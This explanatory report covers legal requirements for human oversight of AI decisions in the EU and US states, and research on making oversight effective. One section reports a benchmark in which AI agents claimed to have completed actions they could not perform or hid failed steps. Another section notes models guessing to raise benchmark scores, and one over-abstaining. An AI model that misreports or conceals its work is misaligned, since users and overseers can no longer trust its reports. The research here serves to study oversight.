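### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act's oversight rules cover only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as some medical devices, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

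The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover the eight areas listed in Annex III. In education, the list includes deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned and detecting cheating. It also includes selecting job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits, scoring people's credit, pricing life and health insurance, predicting whether someone will reoffend, and helping judges. Other areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure and migration. The list is exhaustive and doesn't include companionship, so a companion chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because its user is a lonely teenager.

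A provider can't avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, because in the Commission's view a system's purpose stays the same whoever checks its output. A provider can claim an exemption if, for example, the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which might include sorting benefit claims by language. A system that profiles people is never exempt, which rules out software that ranks claimants by their likelihood of fraud. A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, because the draft guidelines treat linked parts as one system if together they influence the decision.

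### What the overseer must be able to do

The main oversight rule, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A provider can build them into the system, specify steps for the organisation using it, or do both.

Suppose a benefits office buys a system that recommends which claims to refuse. Article 14 requires the provider to supply it in a form that enables the caseworker to do five things.

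| What Article 14 requires | What it could mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | She knows that the system has no medical records, and she can see that refusals doubled overnight |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Her training includes wrong recommendations that other caseworkers accepted |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a risk score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of fraud |
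| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can grant a claim that the system would refuse |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt a batch of refusals before the letters go out |

The provider only has to enable her to do these things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". A warning on the screen might therefore satisfy the second requirement even if she kept accepting nearly every recommendation. A claimant's lawyer could reply that Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and that a system fails this test if its overseers miss most of its errors. The Act doesn't define "effectively", so both readings are arguable.

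For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities by deeming it disproportionate, and a false match can do the most harm when these authorities act on it. Under a separate rule, police who use such a system on recorded footage may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output.

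According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The deployer must tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or helps to make decisions about them. The requirement for support could matter a great deal, since a caseworker with 30 seconds per claim can't make much use of her authority to override the system.

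These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14. Systems already on the market by the new dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so some employers and banks could use an older system for years without these duties.

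### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, such decisions should not concern a child.

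The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scores were in dispute. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not the agency.

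The Court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the Court treated the score itself as the decision. It was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its scoring and the bank, which generally didn't know how the score came about, couldn't explain it. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to object before it protects them.

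Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the first argument depends on a finding of fact about how banks used the scores. If lenders treated another agency's score as one factor among many, that agency might win a similar case. The Court set no percentage at which a score counts as a decision.

The reasoning in the SCHUFA case is clearly relevant to an employee who signs off a machine's recommendation, although the case was not about that situation. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 address it directly. Under these guidelines, human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

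Imagine two banks whose software each recommends refusing 1,000 loan applications in a month.

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee sees | Name, score and a "confirm" button | The full application and bank statements |
| Power to reverse | Only with a manager's approval | Her own |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Total time | About 5.5 hours | 250 hours |
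| Refusals reversed | 2 | 60 |

The first bank's sign-off is almost certainly too nominal to count. Its employee lacks the authority and information that the guidelines call for, and the bank refuses 99.8% of applicants with a bad score, which fits the Court's phrase "almost all cases". The second bank's decisions are probably human, even though its employee agrees with the software 94% of the time.

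A regulator couldn't settle the question from the number of reversals alone. If the second bank's software had made only two mistakes, a careful employee would also have reversed only two refusals. The regulator would also have to look at what the bank's employee could see, how much time she had and whether she was free to disagree.

The two EU laws also give banks different incentives. If a person genuinely reviews a decision, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply, and the applicant has no right under that article to contest the result. Under the AI Act, a credit-scoring system stays high-risk however carefully someone reviews its scores.

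### Colorado's right to a second look

In the United States, most comparable rules come from the states. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. Industry criticised it, a federal lawsuit challenged it, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while legislators worked on a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, the governor signed the narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original was due to start on 30 June.

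The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision must get an explanation within 30 days, and can then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained to review the decision, have the power to change it, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer also needs to know the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors that produced its output.

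Colorado also requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output". This is stricter than the AI Act, which requires only that the reviewer be able to stay aware of automation bias, not that they avoid it.

But the law requires this review only if the person asks for it, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a landlord's software wrongly rejects 50 tenants and five of them ask for a review, the reviews can correct at most five of the mistakes. The privacy advocacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many organisations likely to use such software are exempt. It adds that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected tenant can't sue under it.

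The law also exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, as long as they don't produce a score, recommendation or similar inference that influences the outcome. This is a significant gap for language models, because a summary that leaves out a tenant's stay in hospital can make three missed rent payments look like carelessness, and the person reading it has no reason to suspect anything is missing. The Commission's draft guidelines are stricter, denying the exemption for preparatory work if the output materially influences how someone examines an individual case.

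Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require organisations to describe any human reviewer's role and give specific reasons, so "internal standards" would not be enough. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that reviewers would have to be trained, have real authority and, where feasible, be independent. They could not use automated help in the review, which would rule out asking a second model to check the first. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the draft also addresses how much reviewers need to know about the subject and whether the original decision-maker may conduct the review.

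The state issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", a phrase the draft doesn't define. A lawsuit by xAI could still delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

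### California, insurers, therapists and chatbots

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but have a very different threshold. California's apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Like Article 22, this gives businesses an incentive either to have a real reviewer or to claim falsely that they have one.

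Some state laws reserve a particular decision for a professional. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified health professional to make the decision when a health insurer denies, delays or changes care on grounds of medical necessity, though software can assist. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. These laws are easier to enforce than a general duty of oversight because an inspector can at least ask which professional made the decision, but they don't prevent that professional from approving whatever the software suggests.

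Laws on companion chatbots are meant to stop users from relying on the machine alone, but they mostly don't require a person to oversee it. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page describes a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operators will have to tell users that they are talking to AI, follow a protocol when someone mentions suicide or self-harm, and protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence. They will not be allowed to present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. A similar California law, in effect since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person.

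### How good does the overseer have to be?

The laws describe a good overseer with words such as "competence", "authority" and "meaningful". Ben Green objected that earlier policies relied on people to oversee algorithms without evidence that they can, and his objection applies to most of these laws too. None of them specifies what share of errors a reviewer must catch or what share of correct decisions a reviewer may overturn.

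An inspector can't work out those shares from how often a reviewer disagrees with the system. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions and gets two wrong. One reviewer reverses the two wrong decisions and leaves no errors. Another reverses two correct decisions and leaves four errors. Both agree with the system 98% of the time, and both might have the same training certificate. To tell them apart, the inspector has to know which decisions were right.

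*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to assess compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A checklist is easy to use, but an organisation can tick every box and still have ineffective oversight. Testing whether overseers catch errors is more informative, but it takes more work, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after a system update.

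So far, regulators' guidance mostly covers the conditions for good review, not its results. The 2018 data protection guidelines cover the reviewer's authority and competence, and Colorado's August draft covers training and independence. The Commission's draft guidelines specify which systems need oversight, but not how well it has to work. Technical standards are supposed to fill in some of the AI Act's details, but they were late, which is one reason the Commission proposed the delay.

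Neither Article 26 nor Colorado's statute expressly requires organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. A law could require this without setting a minimum catch rate. It could reasonably leave out a single minimum for all tasks, because missing an error in an emergency call is far worse than missing one in a scholarship award, and a reviewer has minutes for the first and perhaps days for the second. The system logs that Article 26 requires might show how often a caseworker overrode a recommendation, but they won't show whether she was right to do so.

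## How can human oversight be made to work?

Human oversight can reduce errors if a system passes doubtful cases to a person, and if that person can recognise a mistake and has the power to correct it. Both conditions are hard to meet. Language models often act when they should stop or ask, and most advice on helping reviewers is based more on argument than on measurement. In an experiment on AI-assisted research, human checkpoints and fixed computer code together cut failures from 72% to 16%, but much of that reduction may have come from the code.

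### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person can reliably reduce risk only under four conditions.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does, or its effects | The stop button doesn't work |
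| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to avert it | The screen shows a score without the evidence behind it |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that attention drifts |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | A racist overseer of university admissions overrides high rankings of people of colour |

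A caseworker who knows that a refusal is wrong can't prevent the harm without the power to reverse it. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions make a person morally responsible for the result. On that view, the operators at Three Mile Island were less responsible for the accident because they lacked epistemic access to the water level.

The conditions are more useful for finding faults in a planned arrangement than for proving that it works. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing an admissions tool may need only a way to override its ranking. An employer may discover that a reviewer knew too little only after she has missed an error. A later framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), evaluates oversight by whether it makes harm less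 likely and less severe. It also requires errors to be detectable, since even a skilled and motivated caseworker can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones if they look the same on the screen.

### Making "I don't know" pay

A system can help its overseer by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. Ordinary tests discourage this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". An unsure model can earn a point on those tests only by guessing, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess.

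Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how each question will be marked. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 points, so one mistake cancels nine correct answers.

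| Chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary marking | Expected score, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | +0.5 |

A model with an 80% chance of being right should guess under ordinary marking and say "I don't know" under the new rule. The rule gives the model a reason to abstain, but it doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes about an equivalent rule.

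Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, all four had negative scores, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means fewer than 90% of the answers the model gave were right.

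In one simple check, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1 point, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. Under ordinary marking, it lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer competing on accuracy has a reason to leave the check out. The check also can't catch a mistake that a model makes both times, and GPT-6.2 Astra's errors in *Humanity's First Exam* were mostly persistent.

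Whether a model abstains can also depend more on the prompt's wording than on the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

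*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the larger GPT-4o did respond to the threshold but was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time even though the threshold was only about 46%. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is declining the right questions.

### When to pass a case to a person

When a model abstains on a benefits claim, a person still has to decide it. Passing a decision to a person is called deferral, and whether it is worthwhile depends on comparing costs. Moon traces the idea of a cost-based threshold to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

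Let p again be the model's chance of being right. Let E be the cost of an error, R the cost of a person's time, and h the share of these cases that the person gets wrong. Deferral is cheaper when:

(1 − p) × E > R + h × E, or 1 − p > h + R / E

Suppose a wrong decision costs £1,000 in hardship and appeals, a review costs £30, and caseworkers get 4% of claims wrong. The system should refer a claim to a caseworker when its own chance of error is above 7%, which is the caseworkers' 4% error rate plus 3% for the review (£30 divided by £1,000). If an error costs £10,000, the threshold falls to 4.3%. But the system would probably refer the harder claims, and if caseworkers get 10% of those wrong, the threshold for a £1,000 error rises to 13%. An office that measured its caseworkers only on ordinary claims would set the threshold too low and refer too many claims.

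Sterz and colleagues describe a variant in which the software draws up a shortlist that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the list has only one answer, the software decides, and if it has several, a person picks one. On some tasks, people who had to choose from such a list were more accurate. But the list will sometimes omit the right answer, and then the person can't choose it.

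Abstention and deferral both rely on p, and a badly calibrated model gives the wrong value for p. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on each of 100 cases but gets only 75 right. Because 95% is above both thresholds (90% for the scoring rule and 93% for the benefit claims), the model never abstains or defers.

| | What 95% confidence implies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Total score with t = 0.9 | +50 | −150 |
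| Wrong decisions on 100 claims | 5 | 25 |
| Cost of those decisions | £5,000 | £25,000 |

Having caseworkers decide the same 100 claims would have cost £7,000, including their time and their own mistakes. A model with too little confidence makes the opposite mistake by sending caseworkers claims it would have decided correctly, which leaves them less time for the claims that need it.

Developers can correct a model's confidence using its record on past questions and let ordinary software apply the threshold. In Moon's tests, this clearly helped at a threshold of 0.5 when the past questions resembled the new ones. But when Moon calibrated the models on one set of trivia questions and applied a threshold of 0.75 to another set, they scored worse than if they had never answered. An office that calibrates its software on last year's claims runs a similar risk if the rules or the claimants change.

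### Do AI agents ask before they act?

Deferral also fails when a model doesn't notice that something is missing. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested this on AI agents, which answer questions and also carry out tasks with software tools. Each agent acted as a car's voice assistant, with 58 tools for things like navigation, email and climate control, and 19 rules to follow. Another language model played the driver.

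Of the 240 tasks, 100 were ordinary. Another 90 were impossible, because the researchers had removed a tool, a setting or a piece of information. If the driver wants to go to Paris and the route search is missing, the agent should say that it can't find a route. The other 50 requests were unclear. For example, the driver may not have said which of several routes to Paris to take. The agent should check the driver's stored preferences first and ask only if they don't settle the matter, since a needless question counts as a failure.

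| Model | Ordinary, right three times out of three | Impossible, right on one try | Impossible, three out of three | Unclear, right on one try | Unclear, three out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 59% | 48% | 58% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 74% | 57% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 74% | 60% | 46% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 39% | 31% | 34% | 22% |

No model handled even half of the unclear requests correctly three times in a row. About 90% of the analysed GPT-5 failures on these requests came from acting too soon. GPT-5 sometimes guessed what the driver wanted and sometimes asked the driver about something it could have looked up.

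The errors on impossible tasks are more worrying for oversight, because a driver who hears that everything went well has no reason to look for a problem. GPT-4.1 often reported that it had done something it couldn't do. GPT-5 more often concealed what it couldn't do, for instance by not mentioning that it was unable to run a required weather check.

The simulated driver's mistakes caused some of the failures. In a check of five tries per task, they lowered GPT-5's consistency by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the kind of task. No people did the tasks for comparison, and models released since may do better. Kirmayr and colleagues add that a real car would normally have separate software that checks safety-critical actions whether or not the agent recognises its own limits.

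### Checkpoints in AI-assisted research

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes two versions of a system that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to propose a social science research question, analyse a dataset and write a paper. One version ran from start to finish on its own. In the other, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a researcher had to approve the question, the method and the decision to publish. The researcher approved the question and method before seeing the results, so they couldn't choose a method based on the answer it gave.

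Three experts evaluated 100 runs of each version. They found at least one critical failure in 72% of runs without checkpoints and 16% of runs with them. Invented references or facts were the main problem in 21 runs without checkpoints and 3 with them. The improvement was largest on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. Very little published research uses that dataset, so the model had probably seen less about it in training.

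A smaller experiment with 80 runs separated the effect of the people from that of the code.

| Failure rate | Human checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Fixed code alone cut the failure rate from 70% to 35%, and checkpoints alone cut it to 45%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the difference between 35% and 20% is three runs, which could easily be due to chance.

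The study's method of counting failures also favours the checkpoints. It counted a run as a success when the researcher refused to publish a flawed paper. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop bad claims, but a checkpoint that rejected every paper would have a failure rate of zero. This rule probably explains why only 16% of runs failed overall even though 35% lacked a credible way to establish cause and effect.

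In one run, the system studied whether a rural health insurance scheme in China reduced inflammation, using city dwellers as the comparison group. The two groups were already diverging before the scheme began. The AI reviewers at first understated this problem. The human researcher eventually refused to approve the paper, which stopped an unsupported claim but did not make the study sound.

Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long the people at the checkpoints spent on each decision, or whether different researchers would have decided differently. Their result is encouraging for experts who review a few important choices, but it provides little evidence about a clerk who approves hundreds of recommendations a day.

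### Helping reviewers catch more errors

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for facts that fit it. For example, a judge who has just read a high risk score is more likely to decide that the defendant is dangerous. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case for a while before deciding partly countered this effect, although people accepted the system less. A stricter approach is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own.

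Judging each case before seeing the model's answer takes a reviewer about as long as doing the task without AI, and any disagreements still have to be settled. Suppose a reviewer gets 10% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, the model gets 2% wrong, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 116 cases, and the model will be right in 98 of them. If the reviewer always kept her own answer, there would be 100 errors, compared with 20 if the model's answers were used alone. Having reviewers judge first makes most sense when they are at least as good at the task as the model, or when a third person can examine the disagreements.

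An organisation that can't check every decision can check a sample. A random sample is good for estimating the error rate but catches few errors. If a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, checking 500 at random will find about five. Reviewers will probably catch more if they concentrate on cases that are unusual or could do serious harm, but they can't use those cases to estimate how many errors remain among the rest. Sterz and colleagues suggest, for instance, that software could set aside hiring decisions that were obviously fair and leave the others to a person. They offer this as a plausible aid but don't measure its effect. If the software wrongly sets a decision aside as fair, the reviewer never sees it.

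Samples also can't show how many errors a reviewer misses unless someone knows the right answers. One solution is to plant test errors among the real cases, much as airport security systems add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 80%, with an uncertainty range of about 67% to 89%. The organisation also needs cases it knows the model got right, to measure how often she overturns correct answers. From these two rates and the model's error rate, it can calculate whether her review reduces errors.

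Planted errors will overstate the catch rate if they are easier to spot than real ones, and somebody has to remove them before they affect anyone. Direct evidence that planted errors help people check language models seems to be lacking. The nearest support is research on training, which suggests that practising on a system's mistakes can make people better at recognising them, but Sterz and colleagues say the benefits of such training have been inconsistent.

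Exhaustion and time pressure both undermine the conditions for good oversight, which justifies limiting reviewers' workload, but there is no established number of cases that a person can safely review in an hour. An organisation could find its own limit by reducing the caseload until the measured catch rate (the share of errors that reviewers catch) stops rising. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that the job should also be motivating and satisfying. Its advice is based on design workshops and theories of work, not on measured catch rates.

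Reviewers who fear blame already have a reason to agree with the system, and having to write a report after every override can strengthen that reason. Asking them to also justify a random sample of their approvals would offset some of this effect.

### Loosening oversight in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by physicians.

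| Patients | What a physician does | What the review can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Stop an error before it reaches the patient |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Correct an error, perhaps after treatment has begun |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Mostly estimate how often errors occur |

The contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and specifies that Utah does not endorse the technology. It also bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system's outputs, so the company is responsible for a prescription even if no doctor has seen it.

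The first 500 patients can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If a serious error affects a share r of patients, independently of one another, then the chance that n patients include at least one such error is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of at least one in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
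| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If the doctors find no serious errors in n patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 / n, as a rule of thumb at 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500, at the end of the second stage. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without a serious error. If the weekly sample covered 50 patients, reviewing that many would take 60 weeks, longer than the agreement lasts.

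These figures hold only if the doctors notice every error. If they notice only 60%, the chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 error among 500 patients drops from 39% to 26%. Some errors may also not show up in the records. Doctors generally advise against certain acne creams during pregnancy, but if a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant and the system doesn't ask, the reviewing doctor may see nothing wrong.

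Five hundred patients may still be enough for acne creams, because most mistakes with them would do little lasting harm. Doctors will also see smaller and more frequent mistakes, which can give an early warning.

The case for loosening oversight is weaker in Utah's older pilot with Doctronic, whose system renews about 190 common medications, including drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs before full automation. Even if they find no errors in those 250, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and a mistake with a diabetes drug can be dangerous. However, the system renews only drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation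 Agreement* page.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board has challenged the Doctronic pilot. Hooper Lundy reports that the state's AI office declined to suspend it, finding that the system was operating safely and noting that physicians still oversaw the current phase. That finding supports continuing the supervised phase, but it is weaker evidence that the system will be safe once supervision ends.

A company could also find rare errors faster than by waiting for them to turn up among real patients if it ran thousands of simulated consultations in which the patient leaves out a pregnancy or an allergy, or has a rash that isn't acne. Simulated patients gave misleading results in the British study of medical chatbots, so these tests should only supplement the doctors' reviews. The company should also restart the count when it changes the underlying model, because results from the first 500 patients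 are evidence only about the system that treated them.
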